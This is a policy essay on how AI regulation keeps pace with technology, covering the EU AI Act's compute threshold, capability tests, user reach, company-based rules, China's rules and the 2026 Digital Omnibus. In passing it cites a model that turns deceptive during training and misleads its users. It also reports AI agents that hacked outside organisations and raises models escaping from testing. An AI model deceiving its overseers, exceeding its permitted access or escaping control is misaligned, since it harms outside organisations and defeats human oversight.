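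### Was foresight the problem?

Better foresight might still have changed little. Outsiders explained the gap in August 2021, but the Council's first response was to exempt the developers. Uuk writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore", which suggests that politicians had been able to ignore it until then.

The compute threshold is stronger evidence for this view, because nobody involved needed a scenario to learn that it was becoming outdated. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology develops, so the negotiators clearly expected this. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

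The 2021 case is less clear. The governments were willing to extend the law in other ways: the Council of the European Union's text of November 2021 exempted general-purpose systems, but it also added insurance, digital infrastructure and the control of emissions to the high-risk list. Adding a use was easy because the draft already had a list of uses. It had no equivalent for models, so anyone who wanted duties for model developers had to invent them and persuade other governments to accept them.

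If the Commission's draft had included such duties, their opponents would have had to get them removed. They might have succeeded, but the Council later accepted such duties anyway, so many governments were evidently open to the idea. A test before April 2021 would probably have led to that debate earlier and given it a better starting point. A test in December 2023 might have made the negotiators explain their choice of number, but they already knew enough to choose differently.

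### What a test adds to a warning

A test requires more than a warning that shows a text will fail, because the tester also has to write a replacement and try it on the same cases. Doing this would have helped with Article 52a, which could make an ordinary employer the provider of someone else's chatbot.

A test would also have helped in Parliament. According to *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, written early in 2023, members were reportedly considering a last-minute addition of AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing to the high-risk list. A hotel that sent guests AI-written booking emails might then have needed a conformity assessment, and that one ordinary case is enough to show that the category is too broad.

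Some outsiders proposed remedies that drafters could have tested. In an online forum discussion of Article 52a, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a commenter suggested that developers look for customers using their models for high-risk purposes, check whether those customers' systems were in the EU's database, and report any that were missing to the authorities. The Council had no obligation to respond to the comment. The idea has obvious difficulties with privacy and with models that people run on their own computers, but the commenter specified who would have to do what.

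Officials have to answer the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. When it rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020, they had to revise and resubmit it, and the Board later noted "substantial changes and significant improvements". So an internal check with the power to send work back can get results that a consultation response can't.

But the Board's questions were too general to expose this gap. An official can explain in general terms how to identify high risks, or what success would look like, without changing the draft's structure. A question like "What must OpenAI do if a company uses GPT-3 to mark exams?" is much harder to answer vaguely.

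### What a test would have cost

The Board's review gives some idea of how long a formal check takes. Officials submitted the assessment on 18 November 2020, and the final opinion is dated 22 March 2021, about four months later. The revision took ten weeks of that time, during which OpenAI presented DALL-E and Tamkin and colleagues published their workshop account. Officials could have tested GPT-3 against the draft during the revision with little or no extra delay.

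If the test had led to a second rejection, the proposal might have come out in the summer of 2021 instead of April. That delay would have mattered, because a law doesn't protect people while it is still a draft. But it would have been short compared with the year the Council spent moving from an exemption to duties for developers.

Fixing the 2021 draft earlier would not necessarily have produced a stronger Act. Legislators could still amend the Act when ChatGPT appeared because negotiations had been slow. A better first draft might have passed sooner, with modest duties for developers and no separate tier for the most capable models. Legislators would then have had to reopen a finished law to add one. Nobody can know whether this would have happened.

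Testing can also lead drafters to write rules for things that never happen or matter less than expected. The proposal already included rules somewhat like this. The European Commission's assessment named "continuous adaptation" as one of five characteristics that made AI risky, and the draft had special requirements for high-risk systems that kept learning after sale. But the parameters of the model behind ChatGPT changed only when OpenAI retrained it, not while people talked to it.

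Those requirements did little harm, because a company whose system didn't keep learning could ignore them. A rule that applied to everyone would have been a more expensive mistake. One participant in the October 2020 workshop suggested that systems like GPT-3 should encourage more use of cryptography to show where media came from. If the Commission had made that compulsory for all published text, every newspaper and small business would have paid for it from the start, whether or not the expected flood of fake articles arrived. If the duty had begun only when a regulator found such articles spreading widely, publishers would have paid nothing until then.

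## Choosing what a rule applies to

Duties under the 2021 draft depended on what a company intended its product for, and the 2023 threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model. A drafter could instead base a rule on a technique, a test result, the number of users or the company itself. Each choice fails under a different kind of change, so it can help to combine two that are unlikely to fail together.

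| What the rule applies to | Example | What would defeat it | Main cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | The AI Act's high-risk list | A harmful use missing from the list, or a product with no single use | Every business with a listed use has to comply |
| A technique | China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-made and AI-altered media | A new method that gives the same result | Little at first, then repeated amendments |
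| A model above a training-compute threshold | The AI Act's upper tier; California's SB 53 | Cheaper training, or more computation per answer | Little, though the counting rules grow complicated |
| A measured capability | Article 51(1) of the AI Act | Tests that every good model passes | Running the tests and replacing them |
| The number of users | The EU's Digital Services Act | A dangerous model with few users | Collecting comparable counts from many companies |
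| The company | The revenue test in SB 53 | A small company that catches up cheaply | Checking accounts and corporate structures |

### Uses and techniques

A rule that lists the uses it covers works while people do harm in familiar ways, but legislators have to extend the list when a cheap new tool makes another harm common. The AI Act originally banned eight practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page now lists a ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps. This ban applies from December 2026. One such app caused an outcry in 2019, so the Act's drafters could have known about the harm in 2021.

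Other risks are hard to deal with at the point of use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a model that becomes deceptive during training. A company using the model would be unlikely to notice, and might itself be deceived.

They also argue that rules about uses can cost more than rules about models, because many more businesses have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it could include small steps leading up to a final decision. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chose who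 saw the advertisement. A court might have rejected such a literal reading, but employers would have had to rely on the court to do so.

A rule about a technique is easier to check, since an engineer can say whether a product uses deep learning. But the rule doesn't cover a different method that does the same job, and it does cover products nobody is worried about if the named technique spreads to them.

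### Technology-neutral wording

The usual remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which describes a function or an effect and leaves out the method. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), showed that people use the term for several aims. They may want the law to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid favouring one technology, or to last longer. Koops argued that drafters who want a law to last should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that the law still gives people enough legal certainty.

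Chris Reed, a British scholar, was more doubtful in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). He argued that wording abstract enough to cover every technology may not tell anyone how to comply, so regulators have to supply the detail in guidance. Broad wording can also cover less than it seems to. The American evidence rules that Bennett Moses describes ended a long list with "tangible things", but still needed an amendment to cover computer data.

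The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a broad definition can cover a later technology. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. It places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, and defines a search engine as a service that searches the web in response to any kind of query and returns results in any format. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The law did not need amending, but the Commission had to decide that a chatbot was a search engine, and a court could disagree.

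Broad wording carries more risk in the United States than it used to. American courts once deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses the change as a factor in choosing a definition. An agency that stretched an old category to fit a new product would now have less protection if a company sued.

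### How the AI Act's definition of AI changed

The 2021 proposal defined AI by listing three groups of techniques: machine learning; methods based on logic and stored knowledge; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The list left out any future method. It was also too broad, because a simple statistical formula that banks had used for decades could count as AI.

The Council's position of December 2022 dropped the statistical group. The final Act dropped the list and followed a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had revised in November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It also replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives".

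This definition should last longer, but it depends heavily on the word "infers". A recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which leaves it unclear whether many products are covered. A program that fits a straight line to past sales to predict next month's does, in a sense, infer an output from data. The Commission had to publish separate guidelines on such cases, but they do not bind the courts.

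The 2021 draft failed where it sorted systems by intended use, and a technology-neutral definition would not have fixed that. So a drafter who removes every mention of technology from a definition still has to check the other clauses for assumptions about how companies build and sell products.

### Measuring capability directly

Legally, the upper tier of the AI Act already depends on capability, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption. Article 51(1) places a model in that tier if technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

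When designating a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, these include test results, how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this power. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. In April 2026, the Commission's *General FAQ* explained how designation worked but named no designated model. The scientific panel is still new. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

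The Act does not say which tests to use or what score is high enough. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out a method for the Commission's research service. They combine several tests into one score, using a statistical technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted mix of test scores that best captures the differences between models. Their example uses more than 30 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; GPQA Diamond; the hardest problems in MATH; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. With each result written as a number from 0 to 1, the formula is:

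score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator then picks a reference model to set the threshold. The study's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives a threshold of 0.99. A new model that got 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA Diamond, 55% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval would score about 1.25, which is above the threshold. If it got only 40% on GPQA Diamond, it would score about 0.93, which is below it.

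Most models would not need every test. A developer would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise, it would move on to GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that got past both steps would take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. As a rough guide, the study treats a test as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Testing within those limits is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

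However, as models improve, the best and the merely good all score close to 100%, and the tests can no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a test once the three most capable models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. Applying this rule takes judgement, because some tests contain wrong answers. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, excellent models might stall at about 95% and the test would never be retired. The study therefore lets the regulator lower the maximum. It also says that HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing between frontier models by May 2025, so one of the four tests in the study's formula may already have been obsolete when it was published.

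One proposal is to review the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months. A regulator that did this would keep up with the frontier far better than one with a fixed compute threshold, but developers would face changing requirements. When the threshold rose, a model could leave the upper tier without becoming any less capable. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability would instead need a specialised test with a fixed pass mark, because general tests do not measure that ability.

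Capability tests also come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that abilities are hardest to judge during training, and that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring it under the law.

### Counting users

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. In a companion study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with a slight political bias. The bias would hardly matter in one conversation, but across millions it could shift public opinion. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already, though they expect them to be less severe than the worst misuse of a frontier model.

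Reach can be defined as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article written with it. If readers counted, nearly everyone on the internet would be a user of every major model.

Even direct users are hard to count when companies build on each other's models. Suppose a travel company buys access to a language model and puts it into an app with two million users. The company selling access sees only one customer. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that both companies report monthly user figures for each model and that the regulator add them up. Some people would be counted twice, which they consider a minor problem. They expect that hundreds of companies would have to report, and suggest treating reach as a concern only when a model has millions of users.

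Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. GPT-3 already had more developers than that worldwide by March 2021. As more software companies build on AI models, having 10,000 business users may become ordinary. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU covers far fewer services.

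Reach also fits poorly with the AI Act's duties. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a popular but ordinary model could argue that the model poses none. Some of the extra duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would do little about political bias. User numbers can't identify a dangerous model that a company uses only in-house, or one that a few people download and run privately. They may also become less informative as AI agents start calling on other models with no person involved.

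### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose defining a rule's scope by developer rather than by model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule based on spending would not have depended on the model's training compute.

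One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models compares frontier AI with banking. A drug that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank. AI is closer to banking because a developer keeps changing its models and the software around them. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a training method, do not come from a particular model.

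Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. A rule that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify whether a small update needs one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and again before any decision likely to greatly increase ability or risk.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for rules that apply to companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. A law that applied to the companies would leave less doubt about whether it covered such incidents, though it would still have to specify what companies must do during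 tests.

The main objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. The efficiency estimates suggest this spread could happen quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, training that cost one company $1 billion could cost a follower about $10 million two years later, which would put the follower well outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the largest developers would need special supervision even then, because new risks would probably appear with them first.

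They also consider the risk that a company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but expect this to be obvious in such a small industry.

A spending limit has some of the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. If investment keeps growing, a $1 billion limit will cover more companies each year, and a regulator may find it hard to check a foreign developer's accounts. The sample clause also requires a judgement about technology, since the research must be aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Companies and courts could argue about that for a long time. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration.

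A rule can combine the two approaches by using a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulating the company as a whole. SB 53 partly does this by combining a compute threshold with heavier duties for companies with high revenue. But revenue is an imperfect guide to risk, since a new laboratory with billions from investors but no products would escape the heavier duties.

A 2026 Lawfare article described the idea of a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers. According to the article, critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that the body would write stifling rules. The body's rules might be easier to update than a statute, but someone would still have to define a frontier developer.

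### China's successive rules

China regulates AI through narrow rules for particular services instead of trying to cover all of it in one law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues these rules with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, took effect in March 2022. China issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023.

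The provisions' scope held up quite well, although their timing makes them look like another overtaken rule. Unlike the deepfake duty in the EU's 2021 proposal, they covered text as well as images, sound and video, and specifically mentioned question-and-answer dialogue. Providers had to label content that might mislead the public, including text from chatbots that imitated a person. The provisions lacked detailed duties about how developers trained the models behind these services.

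China's regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT launched. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply almost two years later. Because each Chinese rule was narrow, officials could add a new one without reopening the others. They also did not need a parliament's approval, so EU drafters who wrote equally narrow rules would still not be able to move as fast.

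The April draft shows the risk of writing so quickly. It required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and that generated content was true, which no developer of a language model could do. It also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final measures called for effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month limit. Public consultation lasted only a month, but it took place before the rules took effect, and the regulator was willing to change the text.

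Companies then had to follow several overlapping sets of rules. A public chatbot could fall under both the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures, with separate duties on labelling, training data and registration. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after the government approved it.

Drafting quickly also encouraged the regulator to focus on the problem it already cared about most, controlling what the public could read and see. The July measures require content to reflect "core socialist values", but exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without any duties under these measures.

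## Writing in a power to update the rule, and using it

Any basis for a rule can go out of date, so drafters often include a way to change the rule later. A practical way to compare these mechanisms is to ask what happens under each if nobody acts, because regulators and legislators are often busy with something else.

| Device | Example | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The EU's 10^25 threshold | The Commission, subject to a veto | The old number stays |
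| Amendable annex | The AI Act's list of high-risk uses | The Commission, subject to a veto | The old list stays |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models | The AI Office and the companies that sign | The old code stays |
| Scheduled review | The yearly check of the AI Act's bans | The Commission, then the legislators | The rule stays |
| Duty to advise | California's SB 53 | A state department, then the legislature | The rule stays |
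| Expiry date | A law that lapses after five years | The legislators, to renew it | The rule ends |
| Automatic indexing | A threshold of one tenth of the largest known training run | Nobody | The number moves |

### How the devices work

Fourteen paragraphs of the AI Act now let the Commission change or add to the law through delegated acts, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Several of them concern annexes, the lists and technical details at the end of a law. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III or remove them but, as in the 2021 draft, only within the eight areas already listed. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a ninth area.

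An annex can also include a catch-all for technologies its drafters did not foresee. In 2026 legislators added Annex XIV, which sets out codes for the kinds of AI each inspection body is competent to assess. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". A catch-all does little harm in a list of inspectors' skills, but in the high-risk list it would leave companies unsure whether they had duties.

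A code of practice keeps the details out of the law. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the EU's code for general-purpose models, which Uuk describes as a way to update expectations without reopening the Act. But signing is voluntary. More than twenty companies have signed, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

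Details left for later may not be written in time. The AI Act relies on technical standards to explain how providers of high-risk systems can comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025. They published the first in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The missing standards became one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

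A scheduled review requires someone to reexamine a rule on a fixed date. Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must assess every year whether the Act's bans and high-risk list need changes. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to add new high-risk areas. The Commission can conclude that nothing needs to change, and the legislators can ignore a report that recommends changes.

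California took a similar approach in SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, how early a company could tell that the law applied to it. The department reports to the legislature, which alone can change the 10^26 threshold and has no deadline for acting on the advice. The vetoed SB 1047 would instead have let a state agency set new thresholds by regulation.

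An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends unless they renew it. But a deadlocked legislature could lose a rule that most of its members want. The Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts have a weaker kind of expiry date. They last five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### How the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold

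Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold, and Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the delegated act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies both institutions.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three.
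4. If either objects, the act fails. If neither does, it enters into force. This can happen before the three months are up if both confirm that they will not object.

Parliament and the Council can't rewrite the act during this process, so there is no negotiation over the wording. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in January 2027, it could be in force by April, or by about July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

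The European Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time, although delegated acts already in force would remain valid. The current five-year term began on 1 August 2024, and the Commission has to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends.

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission therefore has a duty to update the thresholds, but it also judges when an update is necessary, and the article sets no date for that judgement.

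It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. The article gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more companies afford large training runs. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should rise with the frontier, but a Commission that wanted to leave it unchanged could cite the conflict between the two examples.

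### A power the Commission has not used

By 2025, Erben and colleagues had advised the Commission to set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved and how quickly training was becoming more efficient. The largest training runs roughly double in size every six months, so a regulator would have to allow for that growth when setting each new threshold.

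They advised the Commission to try its other powers, such as designating individual models, before lowering the threshold. They also tentatively favoured a permanent body that followed the evidence continuously over a committee that met occasionally, though they accepted that this could surprise companies more often.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital laws.

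The wider effort to amend the AI Act moved faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026 without changing the threshold.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal list from February 2026 that gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the same list gave high priority to a review of the compute threshold. A review need not change the threshold, however, and in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 in late November, and no later act appears to have changed it.

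The Commission does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. Bertuzzi presents the issue as a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Predictability would have been a reasonable concern in early 2026, when companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August. The Commission may also have been unsure which number to choose. Epoch AI's list had only two models above 10^26, so following the advice immediately would probably have left the Commission with too few models to examine. However, Epoch AI's median forecast is for about 30 models above that number by 2027.

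So keeping the 10^25 threshold for a while was defensible. But nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it decided to keep the number or didn't get round to changing it. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish a reasoned decision on fixed dates, even if it decides to change nothing. If Article 51(3) had required one every six months, the Commission would have had to explain itself four times since the Act entered into force.

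### A threshold that moves by itself

Indexing removes the need for a decision. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run:

threshold = largest known training run ÷ 10

In December 2023 the largest known run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate on Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The threshold would have been:

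December 2023: 5 × 10^25 ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

February 2025: 4.6 × 10^26 ÷ 10 = 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the first figure. Seven months later the model would have dropped below the threshold because of something xAI had done, even though its abilities would have been the same and people could still have downloaded it.

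The formula also depends on the Grok 3 figure, which is an estimate. If it were off by a factor of three in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, and Llama 3.1 405B could fall on either side. It would be unreasonable to fine a developer based on a threshold this uncertain.

If the largest run is secret, the threshold will be too low. Suppose the largest runs have kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Gemini Ultra. The largest would now be about 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold should be 4.9 × 10^26. If Grok 3 were the largest run outsiders knew of, the threshold based on it would be less than a tenth of what it should be, and the regulator would have to deal with many models far behind the frontier.

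Secrecy also gives companies some control over the threshold. If the leading company announced a run of 5 × 10^27, a competitor with a 10^26 model would immediately lose its extra duties. A leader that wanted its competitors to stay regulated could keep the run secret. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure.

A regulator could use confidential reports instead, since developers in the EU already have to notify the Commission of models above the threshold. But it would have to publish the resulting threshold, and anyone could multiply that by ten to get the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide the exact figure, and the threshold would then move rarely and in large jumps.

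If the largest training run shrinks, the threshold's effect depends on whether the rule counts all past runs or only recent ones. A leading developer can scale down, as OpenAI did when it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Suppose every company did the same and the largest run of the next year used only 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run *ever* would stay at 4.6 × 10^25 and miss a very capable new model trained with 4 × 10^25. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run *in the past year* would fall to 10^25 and cover that model. It would also cover Llama 3.1 405B again, years after its release.

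A single unusual run could also distort the threshold. If one company spent 5 × 10^27 FLOP on a model that turned out badly, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and could release every better model from the extra duties. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend of frontier models, which one run would affect much less. A drafter could also base the threshold on the third-largest run, or limit how far the threshold could move in a year.

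With these repairs, an indexed threshold needs a definition of "known", a time window, protection against outliers and someone to publish the result. It is then much like a twice-yearly review, except that the person doing the calculation can't consider other evidence. Indexing makes most sense as a default. The number would move by formula unless the regulator published a reason to set a different one, so it would no longer stay fixed when the regulator did nothing.

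### Reopening the law: the 2026 Digital Omnibus

Delegated acts can only change what the law allows them to change. The Commission can't use one to ban a new practice, so Parliament and the Council must amend the law to do that.

The Digital Omnibus on AI began as an attempt to make the AI Act easier to follow. National leaders had called for action in October 2024 after two reports on Europe's economy, and the Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the proposal contained no new bans.

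Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Spain proposed a ban. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments from early March, Belgium supported the idea but warned against letting it delay the other amendments. The recitals of the final law refer to the widespread use of AI systems that make such images and to the spread of "nudification" apps, but do not name Grok.

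| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, without the ban |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council adds the ban to its negotiating position |
| Late March 2026 | Parliament adds a similar ban, and negotiations begin |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

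The ban therefore took less than nine months to go from the Council's position to application. That is not much slower than a delegated act could be, counting the Commission's preparation. But the conditions were unusual. Few people wanted to defend nudification apps. The original deadline for the high-risk rules was also close, and the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that governments wanted a deal in time to meet it. The Act's yearly review was supposed to identify missing bans, but this one came from governments and members of Parliament after a scandal.

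The negotiators also avoided the weakness of the 2021 draft. The new ban covers systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so a company can't avoid the ban by describing its product as an ordinary image generator. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so providers will have to do more as protective techniques improve, even if nobody amends the text.

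### What else changed

The same law loosened other rules. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the standards could be late again.

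The delay has a lasting effect because of an exemption for existing products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same program after the duties begin without having to meet them. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

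Legislators also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their employees understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" too, so fewer AI features in products count as high-risk.

Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws in one part of the Act, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts, into a part where most of the Act does not apply directly. According to the Council's negotiating note, this would largely have exempted those sectors from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". The governments refused, and the final law moved only machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

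A supporter of strict AI rules might still consider the Omnibus a success, since it also gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems built on general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it from the other direction, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, so the EU had only gained time. But reopening a law to fix one article is likely to prompt others to propose changes to the rest, a risk that a narrow power to update one number avoids.

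### Objections to rules that change

Companies often prefer a flawed rule they can plan around to a better one that may change. A large training run takes two to six months, and a developer that started below the threshold could finish above it if the rule changed during the run. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a broader version of this complaint about the AI Act, arguing that "systemic risk" is such a flexible category that it builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it.

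Drafters can reduce the uncertainty fairly easily. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of where the threshold is heading and setting a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies. A rule could also apply the threshold in force when training began, so that no developer would acquire new duties mid-run. Most critics of 10^25 want a higher threshold, which would not impose new duties on anyone.

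The democratic objection is harder to answer. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use delegated acts only for "non-essential" parts of a law, and a number that determines which companies have the heaviest duties looks fairly essential. Parliament and the Council can veto a change, but neither can propose a different number, and a veto needs a large majority. In Parliament, that means the votes of more than half of all members, with absent members counted in the total.

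In practice, a full amendment can also leave most members with little choice. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) shows that Parliament adopted the negotiated Omnibus text as a single amendment in June and passed none of the 14 others tabled by two political groups. But members had been able to shape Parliament's position in March, which they could not do with a delegated act. An indexed threshold gives members the least say over each change but the most over the formula. Under SB 53, Californian legislators keep full control but may choose not to use it.

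Regular reviews also give lobbyists regular chances to influence the rule. France and Germany reportedly wanted a higher threshold to help local companies, a reason unrelated to whether those companies' models are dangerous. Developers could also time their announcements to influence a review. But lobbyists can win much more when the whole law is open to amendment, as the Omnibus shows. Reviewing a single number against published criteria limits what they can ask for. Such a review also attracts less attention from journalists and the public, so a regulator should publish who asked for what.

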